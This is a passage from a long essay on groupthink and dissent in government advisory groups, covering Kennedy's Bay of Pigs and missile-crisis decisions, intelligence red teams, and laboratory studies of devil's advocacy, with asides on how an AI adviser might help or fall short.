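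This is a problem for the Chief Skeptic. If a model objects to everything, the leader learns nothing from the fact that it objects, and his chance of being right stays at 70 per cent. The model's ability to argue any side, which looked like an advantage, means that the side it argues is not evidence of which side is right. Its reasons may still be excellent, but the leader has to judge them for himself. It would be better to ask the model for its own assessment first, without revealing a preference, and only then to ask for the strongest case against the plan.

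A leader has less reason to suspect a model than a human adviser, because a model belongs to no faction and isn't competing for anyone's job, but he may still suspect its owner. Chivvis and Kavanagh expected the best-funded agencies to develop the most capable systems, and a president who hears an objection from the Pentagon's model could reasonably wonder whether the objection is really the Pentagon's. He may trust the model more if his own staff run it, but they can also instruct it to be agreeable. Politicians also often expect their staff to cover for them, so a model that told journalists the truth would look disloyal.

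A leader's readiness to reject advice can also change the advice. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) studied an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a leader who can reject them all. The adviser shares the leader's preferences, except that he places no value on what the leader gains by rejecting them all. When that option is moderately attractive to the leader, the adviser favours the project that will look better to the leader, even if another would be better for both of them. So even a loyal adviser may not be frank if he fears refusal. A language model has no such fear, but training that rewards it for having its advice accepted could produce the same bias.

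Suspicion matters least when the leader can check the objection without trusting whoever raised it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026), points out that when a chatbot names its sources, there is no reason to believe that its answer came from them. People can still check whether the sources support the answer, provided that someone has the time and is assigned to do it. In October 1962 civilian experts could check how long it took to move the missiles. McCone's hunch in August about Soviet intentions was also correct, but nobody could check it then, and an AI adviser offering the same hunch would have had little more evidence to show the President than McCone did.

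## What historical records show about dissent in government

Janis worked largely from memoirs and other published accounts, including Schlesinger's. The US government has since declassified many of the papers behind the Bay of Pigs, and historians can listen to Kennedy's secret tapes of the ExComm. These records help explain why an objection doesn't affect a decision, which Janis left somewhat unclear. Sometimes nobody holds the objection, sometimes an official holds it but the leader never hears it, and sometimes the leader hears it and goes ahead. An AI adviser can do little for a leader who has already heard the objection and rejected it.

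### What Kennedy heard before the Bay of Pigs

On 4 February 1961, two weeks after taking office, Kennedy asked Bundy whether the agencies had settled their sharp differences over Cuba. Two days later he asked again and said he wanted to hear of any that remained, according to a chronology on the A-Mark Foundation's website. In his reply of 8 February, which the foundation also quotes, Bundy said that the Defense Department and the CIA were enthusiastic about an invasion, but that the State Department was much cooler because it expected grave political consequences at the United Nations and in Latin America.

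A few days later Schlesinger warned Kennedy, in a *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant*, that the world would attribute the operation to the United States however well the planners disguised it. Rusk, whom Janis describes as a mindguard, argued against the plan at the White House on 18 February. Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge of the plan, opposed him, believing that Castro was growing stronger every day. Rusk preferred to wait and build support in the Organization of American States, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, and Kennedy told the planners to do more work.

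Fulbright gave Kennedy a written objection at the end of March, before speaking at the decisive meeting of 4 April. He called Castro's government a thorn in the flesh but not a dagger in the heart. Chester Bowles, Rusk's deputy, wrote to Rusk on 31 March that the invasion would be a grave mistake. He warned that "many able and dedicated people have become emotionally involved in its success" and urged the government not to proceed "simply because we are wound up and cannot stop" (text reprinted by Teaching American History in Maryland). Rusk kept the objections of Bowles and other officials to himself, but Kennedy still heard a good deal of dissent from people he had reason to respect.

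Most of these objections concerned diplomacy, law and reputation, which were the State Department's business. The plan's military premises drew less criticism. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the first version of the plan a "fair" chance of success, and the general who had chosen the word later said that he meant about 30 per cent. Woolley and McConnell's Chief Skeptic, which would require a number, might have helped here. The CIA also knew things that the plan's critics did not. By the autumn of 1960, its original idea of slipping guerrillas into Cuba was losing its appeal because the island had no "true organized underground", as Bissell put it in a remark quoted in the teaching case *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*. Yet Kennedy's advisers still assumed that an uprising would help the brigade.

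Kennedy went ahead with the Bay of Pigs invasion despite hearing many doubts. Declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs suggest that he judged his options mainly by their political consequences. During the 1960 campaign, he had attacked the previous administration for letting Castro take hold. If he cancelled the invasion, he would have to disband a force of armed and impatient exiles, who would tell everyone that he had lost his nerve. The same kind of evidence suggests that Johnson thought about Vietnam in a similar way. On this reading, Janis exaggerated the comfort of the group and paid too little attention to the leader's fear of political loss.

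Kennedy's main change to the plan fits this reading. The CIA had first proposed a landing near the town of Trinidad, close to the Escambray mountains, where the planners believed the invaders could escape if the landing failed. Kennedy wanted something less conspicuous that he could more easily disown. The planners moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, separated from the mountains by some eighty miles of swamp and rough country. The warnings about world opinion therefore led to a quieter invasion, but one that left the brigade without its escape route.

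*Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) still explains the decisions through group behavior but proposes a different motive, a "runaway norm" in which members compete to outdo one another in extreme action against an enemy. On this account, doubters would have stayed silent because they did not want to look soft, which is closer to fear than Janis allowed.

Janis's defenders can answer much of this. Political anxiety may explain why Kennedy wanted the invasion, but it doesn't explain why able advisers failed to press the CIA about Castro's air force. It might even support Janis's theory, since a leader with a strong preference is one of his conditions for groupthink. Private memoranda don't refute him either, because he was complaining about what went unsaid in the meetings.

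In 1989, the psychologist Clark McCauley reviewed Janis's groupthink cases and concluded that the advisers in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions had mostly complied, agreeing in public while keeping their private doubts. In the other cases, he concluded, the advisers had come to believe what the group believed. Esser (1998), in the research review *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, called this a major extension of the theory, because Janis had mainly had the second process in mind. An awkward question from an AI dissenter can prompt people to voice doubts they already hold, but it is less likely to work on people who have none.

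Less than two weeks after the defeat, Rusk denied there had been a problem, telling senators that the appropriate members of the National Security Council had thoroughly considered all aspects of the project, according to the CIA's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Hearing on Cuba* (1961). He was defending his President and himself. Kennedy drew a different lesson and asked Schlesinger, the adviser who had been right, to study how Britain organised its intelligence service. In a May memorandum posted by the National Security Archive (2026), Schlesinger highlighted how the British kept their clandestine service "under continuous policy control". His remedy was aimed at an agency that had acted ahead of its political leaders, so it fits Allison's view of government better than Janis's.

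### The missile trade that most of the ExComm did not know about

According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, early writings on the missile crisis portrayed "a heroic president and his brother" who made the Soviets back down. Janis based his picture of the ExComm on accounts from that period. The transcripts that Welch and Blight introduced in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* gave historians a much closer view of how the group worked.

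On the morning of Saturday 27 October 1962, Khrushchev publicly offered to remove his missiles from Cuba if the United States removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy thought that most of the world would consider this a fair trade, and he returned to it throughout the day. Most of his advisers argued against him, largely because they expected the NATO allies to feel betrayed. That evening he met with a smaller group in the Oval Office, and they agreed that Robert Kennedy should tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would be gone within months, provided that Moscow kept the assurance secret. They did not tell Vice President Johnson, McCone and several other members of the ExComm. Sorensen admitted in 1989 that he removed the explicit reference to the deal when he edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis.

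When Janis held up the ExComm as a model, he could not have known that its open debate had produced a majority against a concession that became part of the settlement. President Kennedy got around that majority by consulting fewer people. He was the chief dissenter in the room, so a devil's advocate told always to oppose the leader's preference would have sided with the majority.

Stevenson had suggested such a trade a week earlier. According to Qureshi, the White House smeared him as an appeaser like Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who made concessions to Hitler. Kennedy thus privately gave Khrushchev something close to the trade for which Stevenson was publicly blamed. Qureshi also argues that the ExComm wrongly assumed throughout that Khrushchev had sent the missiles as part of a plot against West Berlin. In her account, he was responding to the missiles in Turkey and to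 covert American operations against Cuba. If she is right, the group's members argued vigorously about how to respond but hardly debated what had caused the crisis.

Janis can fairly be defended here too, because on the tapes advisers tell the President for hours that he is mistaken, which people affected by groupthink do not do. McCauley split the crisis into two decisions. The group decided very quickly that it needed a tough military response, and he classed that decision as groupthink. It then chose carefully among the forms such a response could take, and this was the vigilant decision that Janis admired. Groupthink can evidently affect one decision but not the next, even when the same dozen or so people make both.

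### Studies that compare many decisions

Two cases are limited evidence, and several researchers have tried to test Janis's theory on larger sets. *Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987) scored presidential decisions in 19 crises since the Second World War for seven symptoms of defective procedure. Outside experts rated how each crisis had turned out. Decisions with more symptoms tended to have worse results for American interests and were more likely to increase international conflict.

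In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) re-examined the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the study's 19 cases, and found that the study's sources looked incomplete given new evidence. One faulty case does not overturn a pattern across 19, but the other cases were less well documented, so errors in them would be harder to find.

In *Antecedents of groupthink*, Schafer and Crichlow (1996) used the same crises to study what produced the defects. Five conditions were associated with faulty decision-making: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedure, an inflated view of the group, closed-mindedness, and pressure toward uniformity. Neither a homogeneous membership nor a recent failure predicted it. The last result does not support the idea that humiliation at the Bay of Pigs made Kennedy's advisers more careful in 1962.

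Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing political group dynamics*, made the most thorough attempt to check Janis's classification. They read historians' accounts of his seven cases and three others he had suggested as candidates. For each case, they sorted a fixed set of statements by how well each described the group, then compared the result with ideal patterns of groupthink and vigilance. The results matched Janis's classification of all seven of his cases, five as groupthink and two as vigilant. Chamberlain's cabinet, which appeased Nazi Germany, also matched the groupthink pattern.

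The two remaining cases did not match it. President Gerald Ford's advisers planned the 1975 rescue of the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodian forces had seized, and President Jimmy Carter's advisers planned the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Both groups showed more signs of vigilance than of groupthink. The Iranian mission nevertheless failed, and eight American servicemen died in the desert.

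Tetlock and colleagues also tested the links in Janis's causal chain. Faults in a group's structure and procedure strongly predicted the search for agreement, which predicted the symptoms of groupthink, which predicted defective decision-making. Cohesion and a stressful situation were only weakly linked to the search for agreement. This is a serious amendment to Janis's theory, which started from cohesion, but it is good news for reformers because a president can change how he runs meetings more easily than how much his advisers like each other.

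A second study by Schafer and Crichlow (2002), *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, had similar findings. It covers 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, with outcomes rated by 21 foreign policy experts. Stress and lack of time made very little difference. The group's structure and how it handled information were both significantly related to outcomes for the national interest and to the level of conflict afterwards.

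All this work is weakened by its sources, because the researchers judged procedure from books and articles written by people who already knew the outcome. A historian who knows that an invasion failed will look for the silenced doubter and usually find one, but historians don't remark on the same silence before a success. Some of them had presumably also read Janis, so when coders find groupthink in their accounts of the Bay of Pigs, they may partly be finding his influence. Selecting famous disasters to study makes this worse, because if most advisory groups censor themselves to some degree, self-censorship will turn up before nearly every fiasco, even if it caused none of them.

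*Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022) codes every American case in a standard database of international crises, regardless of outcome. The way presidents organised their advisers affected how severe American violence was and how central it was to the response, after controlling for the setting and the balance of power. This is better evidence that advisory structure matters than studies of cases chosen for their outcomes, though using less force is not always the better decision.

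### Advisers' own dispositions

In the largest study, *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2024), Jost, Kertzer and colleagues examined who influences decisions, rather than how good the decisions are. They collected the records of 2,685 meetings at which American presidents discussed foreign policy between 1947 and 1988. About 30 per cent were formal sessions of the National Security Council and the rest were informal. The records contain more than 100,000 contributions from 1,134 people.

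The researchers needed to know how hawkish each person was, meaning how ready to regard force as effective and appropriate. What people said in the meetings was part of what the researchers wanted to explain, so they used Cold War surveys of American foreign policy elites instead. These surveys recorded both opinions and biographical facts such as birth decade, party, education and combat experience. The researchers built a statistical model that predicted the opinions from the facts, then used it to estimate a hawkishness score for everyone in the meetings.

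Open dissent was a normal part of American foreign policy-making. In a sample of 258 meetings, 64 per cent included some debate, and advisers expressed disagreement in 15 per cent of their contributions. Presidents asked others for information or opinions in about a third of theirs.

Hawkish advisers talked more about threats and violence, and dovish advisers more about diplomacy and the adversary's point of view. An adviser more hawkish than 80 per cent of the others was 72 per cent more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than one more hawkish than only 20 per cent. Policy also varied with advisers' dispositions. Jost and colleagues identified 950 decisions about adversaries, 702 of them conflictual and 248 cooperative. They averaged the advisers' hawkishness scores for each meeting, giving more weight to advisers who spoke more. The expected number of conflictual decisions was more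 than three times as high for the most hawkish meeting as for the most dovish.

The President's own hawkishness had no such effect. This counts against Krasner's argument that presidents control policy by appointing people who share their values, as does the finding that hawkishness varied at least five times as much among advisers within an administration as it did between administrations. The results also complicate Allison's rule that where you stand depends on where you sit, because the link between advisers' hawkishness and conflict remained after the researchers allowed for how many people from each department attended meetings. For example, Cyrus Vance and Alexander Haig both served as Secretary of State, but Haig was far more hawkish.

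Eight presidents are too few to show that a president's disposition makes no difference. A president who already wants a confrontation may also invite hawks or let them talk. The researchers reduced this risk, but did not remove it, by controlling for the subject of each meeting and comparing meetings under the same president. The gap between the most dovish and most hawkish meetings is also much wider than any change an ordinary appointment would bring.

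Still, the result means that an AI adviser should be checked for consistent leanings as well as for willingness to disagree with the leader, which is the focus of most of the discussion. A model that disagreed freely but consistently favored force, or consistently opposed it, might shift policy in that direction while appearing to work as its designers promised. In the meetings, people who said more tended to have more influence, and a language model can produce a lot of text.

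### Multiple advocacy

The political scientist Alexander George assumed that advisers would disagree and tried to make use of their disagreement. In 1972 he proposed "multiple advocacy", in which officials who actually favour different policies argue for them before the President. This is authentic dissent, meaning disagreement from someone who holds the minority view, and George wanted a procedure to protect it.

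George set conditions for the debate, because one between unequal sides can be worse than none if the leader comes away believing he has heard everything. No side should have a large advantage in power, competence, information, analytical staff, or bargaining skill. The President has to take part, or at least make sure the process works, and there must be enough time for give and take. George also wanted a "custodian", normally the national security adviser, to oversee the process, strengthen the weaker side, and bring in new advocates for neglected options. The custodian would do this better if he did not push a policy of his own.

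The Bay of Pigs debate had plenty of advocates but met almost none of these conditions. The CIA had spent months and a lot of money on its plan. The State Department had trouble making a case for a plan of its own, as its officials William Pryce and Thomas Mann recalled in interviews on the website of ADST (2017), an American oral history archive for diplomats. Bowles wrote four days before the decisive meeting and had to go through Rusk. The CIA's planners judged their own plan, and the agency's chief analyst was not officially told about it.

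An AI adviser could plausibly help with some of this. A small office with a good model can now produce an alternative plan, or a serious critique of someone else's, in an afternoon. That would narrow the gap in analytical staff if the office had access to the same classified facts as its rival, but it would not have got Bowles admitted to the discussions. If the richest agencies also have the best models, as Chivvis and Kavanagh expect, the gap might widen instead.

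Multiple advocacy can also go wrong. In *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, Mintz and Wayne describe groups with the opposite problem from groupthink, whose members hold so many conflicting views that the group can seem unable to act. A government in that condition needs someone to work out which disagreements evidence could settle, not another dissenter. George's custodian might do that job, but a devil's advocate would make it harder.

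### Devil's advocates in intelligence

George's system depends on finding someone who believes in the minority view, and intelligence agencies have sometimes found no one who did. On 6 October 1973, the day Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, the CIA judged in its daily bulletin that a military initiative made little sense for Egypt. William Colby, the new director of central intelligence, concluded that the facts had been available but analysts had misinterpreted them. He wanted the agencies' work to include "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus".

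His staff tried out a devil's advocate on at least three occasions in 1974, including a meeting of China analysts. They then interviewed the managers who would have to work with a permanent one, and most disliked the idea. Some said that a person who is known to be playing a role drifts toward extreme positions. Others asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with a contrary view that its own author had no reason to think correct. George Carver, who supervised the officers in charge of national estimates, wrote a memorandum entitled "Devilish Advocacy", in which he granted that majorities were sometimes wrong but argued that it was rash to assume they always were.

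Richard Shryock, who had led the inquiry into the 1973 failure, gave the best defence of the idea. He thought the challenger should serve the analysts, not the policymakers, by alerting them to something they had overlooked or unconsciously suppressed. The challenger needed to lack the analysts' preconceptions, be free of the consensus among their colleagues, and not have read all the daily reporting, but did not need to know more than they did. A language model could easily meet the last requirement, since its users decide what it reads. It is much less certain to lack the analysts' preconceptions if it has learned from the same kind of writing that they have.

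A compromise sent to Colby in February 1975 would have reserved the devil's advocate for papers that were unusually important, plainly controversial, or likely to do serious harm if wrong. No record shows that he acted on it. The staff study had already observed that managers were most willing to accept the versions of devil's advocacy least likely to have a real effect. The idea returned after later disasters. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA's director ordered a "red cell" to think unconventionally. In 2005, the commission on the intelligence failure over Iraqi weapons wanted contrarian groups that were "licensed to be troublesome".

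Israel, which had suffered the surprise attack of 1973 directly, did create a permanent unit for dissent. This small department in military intelligence writes papers against the prevailing assessment and can send them to senior commanders and political leaders. According to Israeli press reports, the head of the unit warned in September 2023 that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. The prevailing view that Hamas was deterred did not change, and Hamas attacked on 7 October. An analyst in the signals intelligence service, who was arguing her own view rather than an assigned one, had also warned that summer that a Hamas exercise closely matched a captured invasion plan, but a senior officer dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

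Officers discounted the analyst as well as the unit whose duty was to object, so the artificiality of the unit's role can't fully explain their response. In 1973 American analysts lacked a dissenting interpretation, and a well-informed AI adviser might have offered one. Israel already had at least two in 2023, so a further warning from a machine would have added little unless it came with evidence that the others lacked.

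The American "Team B" exercise of 1976 shows how people can use dissent to attack a policy they oppose. A presidential advisory board, unhappy with the CIA's estimates of Soviet strength, asked for outside teams to compete with the agency's analysts. William Colby, the CIA's director, deflected the request in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted it. Of the three outside teams, those on air defence and missile accuracy worked constructively and attracted little attention. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, was supposed to examine a military question but took on Soviet objectives in general. It wrote a long attack on the agency's analysts, which someone promptly leaked to help the campaign against détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow.

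In this case, dissent was voiced and heard, but its sponsors knew roughly which answer they wanted and chose people accordingly, as one would expect from Allison's bureaucratic politics model. Dissent worked better on the narrower questions, probably because the two sides could argue about evidence. An AI red team could be abused in the same way, and more easily, since whoever writes its instructions can order a harder or softer line without recruiting anyone.

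### Dissent from inside the ranks

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, when the Vietnam War was dividing its staff. Diplomats can use it to send an objection past their immediate superiors to the department's leadership, which promises to answer, and the rules forbid reprisals. The channel addresses the problem of objections that never reach the top, such as Bowles's memorandum or the telegrams that McCone's deputy held back.

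Diplomats can use the State Department's Dissent Channel to get an objection to senior officials, but those officials may be unwilling or unable to change course in time. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, and his colleagues sent a telegram condemning their government's silence about the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger read the protest, kept their policy and removed Blood from his post. In July 2021 about two dozen diplomats in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and they asked for a faster evacuation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said he had read their cable and replied. Kabul fell about a month after they sent it.

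After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US commanders saw that their planners had overestimated the Iraqi security forces and had not foreseen the insurgency. In response, the Army opened a school in 2004 to teach officers to challenge assumptions, and within a decade many of the regional and functional commands had red teams to question their own side's reasoning. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, reports that the school closed in 2021 without a successor and that many commands gave up these teams but kept cells that imitate the enemy.

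Gerber served on the red team at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. In 2013 the command assumed in its plans that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. Her team challenged both assumptions, and later events supported the team. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

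The planners acknowledged these challenges but did little about them. They had no process for writing a contingency plan without an explicit order, no incentive to complicate their work, and no duty to show decision-makers the alternatives. This is a clear example of the organizational process model, since everyone in the room had heard the objection but the routine gave them no way to act on it.

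The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *Breaking the Cycle of Strategic Failure* calls for independent red teams with direct access to leaders. Gerber's experience suggests that access alone would not be enough. She wants commanders to receive red team findings as a required part of a decision, and planners to record why they set a finding aside. American intelligence analysts already work under a similar rule. Such a rule would also suit an AI red team, because a model can produce objections much faster than officers can read them, and officers with no duty to respond will presumably learn to skip them.

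### The warnings that came true

Nearly every warning in this history turned out to be right, which is a reason to suspect selection bias. Journalists and commissions search the files after a disaster for the person who foresaw it, but they rarely search after a success for officials who wrongly predicted failure.

Studying only failed plans can make dissenters look more reliable than they were. Suppose a red team reviews 100 plans, of which ten will fail, and objects to eight of those ten and to 32 of the 90 that will succeed. A historian who studies only the failures would find that the team was right about eight plans out of ten, and would conclude that its commanders were foolish to ignore it. But the commanders received 40 objections, and 32 of them were mistaken.

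The objections were still useful. Plans the team objected to failed one time in five, while plans it passed failed one time in thirty. A sensible commander would therefore look again at any plan that drew an objection, without cancelling every one, especially if failure would be catastrophic and a second look took little effort. Carver's colleagues made a similar proposal in 1975, when they wanted to reserve the devil's advocate for estimates that would do serious damage if wrong.

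Judging whether a real dissent office performs this well would require a list of all its objections, including the foolish ones, compiled before the outcomes were known. Gerber reports only two of her team's challenges, and the accounts of Israel's unit concentrate on the weeks before one attack. An AI adviser could automatically record every objection with a date and a probability, which would let its owners count its false alarms.

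## Experiments on dissent in human groups

Psychologists can give the same problem to dozens of groups, change one condition and compare the decisions, whereas nobody can rerun the Bay of Pigs meetings with a different chairman. Researchers usually settle what counts as a good answer before any group starts talking, so the experiments avoid much of the hindsight that weakens the historical studies. But most of the groups consist of students who have just met, and very little depends on their decisions.

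### Janis's causes in the laboratory

Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies of groupthink, most of which varied cohesion, the cause Janis considered most important. To vary it, some experimenters told group members that their attitudes or personalities were compatible, two others offered a reward to the best group, and another compared friends with strangers.

The results did not support Janis. Three of the experiments found no effect of cohesion in their main analysis. In another, by Leana, members of the less cohesive groups censored themselves more, the opposite of the effect she was looking for. Janis himself had said that people are less afraid to speak among friends, which might explain her result. Mullen and colleagues pooled nine experiments in 1994 and found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though they saw signs of harm in large groups whose members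 were united by liking one another rather than by commitment to the task.

Janis thought cohesion was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient, as The Psychologist explains, so an experiment that changes only cohesion is not a fair test of his theory. Experiments that combine cohesion with other conditions support the theory a little more. Courtright found that cohesive groups voiced the least disagreement when he gave them instructions that limited their deliberation. Turner and colleagues warned some groups that a videotape of their meeting would be shown to training classes if they did badly. Cohesive groups under this threat made poor decisions, but so did groups with neither cohesion nor threat, which the theory doesn't explain. In a later experiment, threatened groups made better decisions if they had an excuse ready for failing. This supports Janis's guess that members agree partly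 to protect their self-esteem.

The evidence that directive leadership contributes to groupthink is much more consistent. Flowers asked groups to play school administrators dealing with an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class, and trained some of the leaders to be directive. The groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Fodor and Smith found much the same when the leader had a strong need for power. In Leana's experiment, groups whose leader announced a preferred solution early tended to adopt it, although the members privately agreed with it less. They complied despite their doubts, as McCauley thought Kennedy's advisers had, and a well-timed question might have brought those doubts out. However, Moorhead and Montanari found that although leaders who promoted a solution discouraged dissent, their groups considered more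 alternatives.

Procedure also matters, though the evidence for this is thinner. Kameda and Sugimori found that groups made worse decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough. Kroon and colleagues had groups of students play prison administrators during a riot, and told some groups that they would have to answer for their decision. Those groups found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks.

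Tetlock's team had reached a similar conclusion from historians' accounts, in which structural and procedural faults predicted the search for agreement, but cohesion hardly predicted it. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. But according to Rose's *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (2011), researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

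### Facts that only one person knows

Groups can also choose badly when nobody is suppressing a doubt. In an experimental task called a hidden profile, members hold different facts, and the group can solve the task only by pooling them. Every member can be honest and sensible and still be wrong.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave a simple example. Three advisers must choose between plans A and B. Of eleven equally important facts, seven favour A and four favour B. All three advisers know the four facts that favour B and one that favours A. The other six facts are divided among them.

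| Adviser | Facts known for A | Facts known for B | First preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | A, by 7 to 4 |

X would switch to A if he heard any two of the four facts for A that he lacks. Suppose each adviser mentions each fact they know with a probability of 0.3. A fact that all three know then has a 66 per cent chance of being mentioned (1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>), while a fact that only one knows has a 30 per cent chance. X will hear at least two of the four missing facts in only about 35 per cent of meetings. The real chance is probably lower, because people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, and all three prefer B.

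Stasser and Titus tested the idea on groups of four students choosing the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member read everything, 83 per cent of the groups chose A, but only 18 per cent did when each member read just two of A's good points, even though the group as a whole still had all eight. Stasser and Titus had warned everyone that other members might have different information, but the warning made little difference. In one version of the task, support for the wrong candidate rose during the discussion, from 61 to 75 per cent. Afterwards members remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had known from the start, but no more of the faults they could have learned from each other.

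The failure of groups to solve hidden profiles is one of the sturdier findings in research on groups. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden profile studies with more than 3,000 groups. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Success depended more on how much of the private information members revealed than on its share of the discussion. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, likewise concluded that discussions fail because members pool too few facts, not because they favor the facts they already share. They also found that some groups failed even when nothing went wrong in the discussion, so pooling all the facts is not always enough.

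### When nobody starts with the right answer

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring out the case for candidate A, but it did not. In some groups, they gave two members information that favoured candidate B and two members information that favoured C. Only 12 per cent of these groups chose A, compared with 24 per cent of the groups in which every member's information favoured B, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

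Twenty years later, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) suggested why in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. Information meant to make people disagree often hadn't done so, and only about a quarter of the groups in the earlier experiment had started with the intended preferences. They therefore asked people for their preferences before forming the groups.

The participants had to pick a pilot for an airline from four candidates. The best had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But every participant saw only four good and two bad points for each of the weaker candidates, and three good and three bad for the best. They then privately named a favourite. The researchers next formed groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same wrong candidate, in others the members favoured different wrong candidates,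 and in others one member favoured the right one. A further set of groups had full information.

When all three members initially favoured the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7 per cent) chose the best one. When members disagreed but all favoured wrong candidates, 12 of 46 groups (26 per cent) chose the best one. The figure rose to 26 of 42 (62 per cent) when one member favoured the best candidate from the start. All 19 groups with full information chose correctly. It made no difference whether two members agreed against a third or all three disagreed.

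People who are wrong can still help a group if they disagree with each other. Groups whose members disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and brought up 71 per cent of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for groups that agreed. In one unanimous group, members told each other whom they preferred but mentioned no facts. Groups that disagreed were also less inclined to keep repeating facts that everyone knew or that favoured the candidates they preferred. They said more about the candidate nobody had initially wanted, and the more they said about him, the more likely they were to choose him.

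The most important comparison here is between 2 successes and 12, and the difference is only just statistically significant by the usual test. The gain is also modest, since nearly three-quarters of the groups whose members were all wrong but disagreed with each other stayed wrong. A dissenter who is right helps much more. Still, the result bears on the common objection that dissenters are often mistaken. That objection has some force if the leader has to decide whether to follow the dissenter's advice, but much less if the dissent mainly makes other people say what they know.

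### Devil's advocates, rival plans and consensus

A leader whose advisers all agree may have to create disagreement deliberately. Researchers have mostly compared two ways of doing this. With a devil's advocate, part of the group proposes a plan, another part criticises it, and the first part revises it until both can accept it. In dialectical inquiry, the second part also builds a rival plan on assumptions that contradict those of the first, and the group debates the two plans. Researchers usually compare these methods with consensus, in which members talk freely until they agree.

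Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in groups working on a business strategy case. Judges rated the groups' recommendations and the assumptions behind them, and both conflict methods led to better decisions than consensus. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy, but the recommendations were about equally good. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), a further analysis, found that groups using either conflict method did better than their average member had done alone, while consensus groups did not.

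Researchers have not settled which form of conflict is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups and found, contrary to the 1986 result, that devil's advocacy gave better assumptions, though it took longer. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis also supports devil's advocacy, the simpler method. In the summary by De Dreu and Weingart (2003), people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. In many of these studies, the baseline was a group of people who simply received an expert's recommendation, rather than a group seeking consensus. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, note that past research found both forms of conflict better than an expert's recommendation alone. A leader who asks a language model for one recommended course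 of action is in much the same position as the people in the baseline groups.

In the 1986 study, however, members of the consensus groups enjoyed the work more and were keener to go on working together. Structured dissent may not always reduce satisfaction. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a management game, and dialectical inquiry gave both the best long-term positions and the most satisfaction.

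Acceptance, meaning how far members stand behind what the group decided, was also highest under consensus in the 1986 experiment. Governments have more reason to worry about acceptance than satisfaction, because officials who do not accept a decision can carry it out slowly or badly. Allison's account of the missile crisis gives some idea of how much room they have to do so. A method that improves the plan but makes the officials who must carry it out less willing to accept it could leave a president worse off. None of these experiments could test that, because the groups never had to carry out their decisions.

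*The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* combines 78 articles on disagreement among top managers and concludes that it harms their organisations. This seems to contradict the laboratory results, but the managers in these studies often disagreed over fundamental questions of strategy. Some of them presumably wanted different things, and as Bendor and Hammond pointed out, people with different goals have to bargain. Students choosing a pilot all want the best one, so arguing is more likely to help them. Managers may also disagree more because their firm is already in trouble.

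### Assigned and authentic dissent

Procedures like these rest on the assumption that an objection has the same effect whether or not anyone believes it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested this by keeping the objection the same and changing only where it seemed to come from.

In their first experiment, as Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes it, each participant thought she was discussing how much compensation to award in a case, but the researchers had written everyone else's arguments in advance. On the first ballot, two others agreed with her that the sum should be low. In some groups a third person also agreed, and in others he argued for a high sum. Some participants believed that he really favored the high sum, and others knew that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate, but his arguments were identical in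 both cases. Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case, which the researchers sorted.

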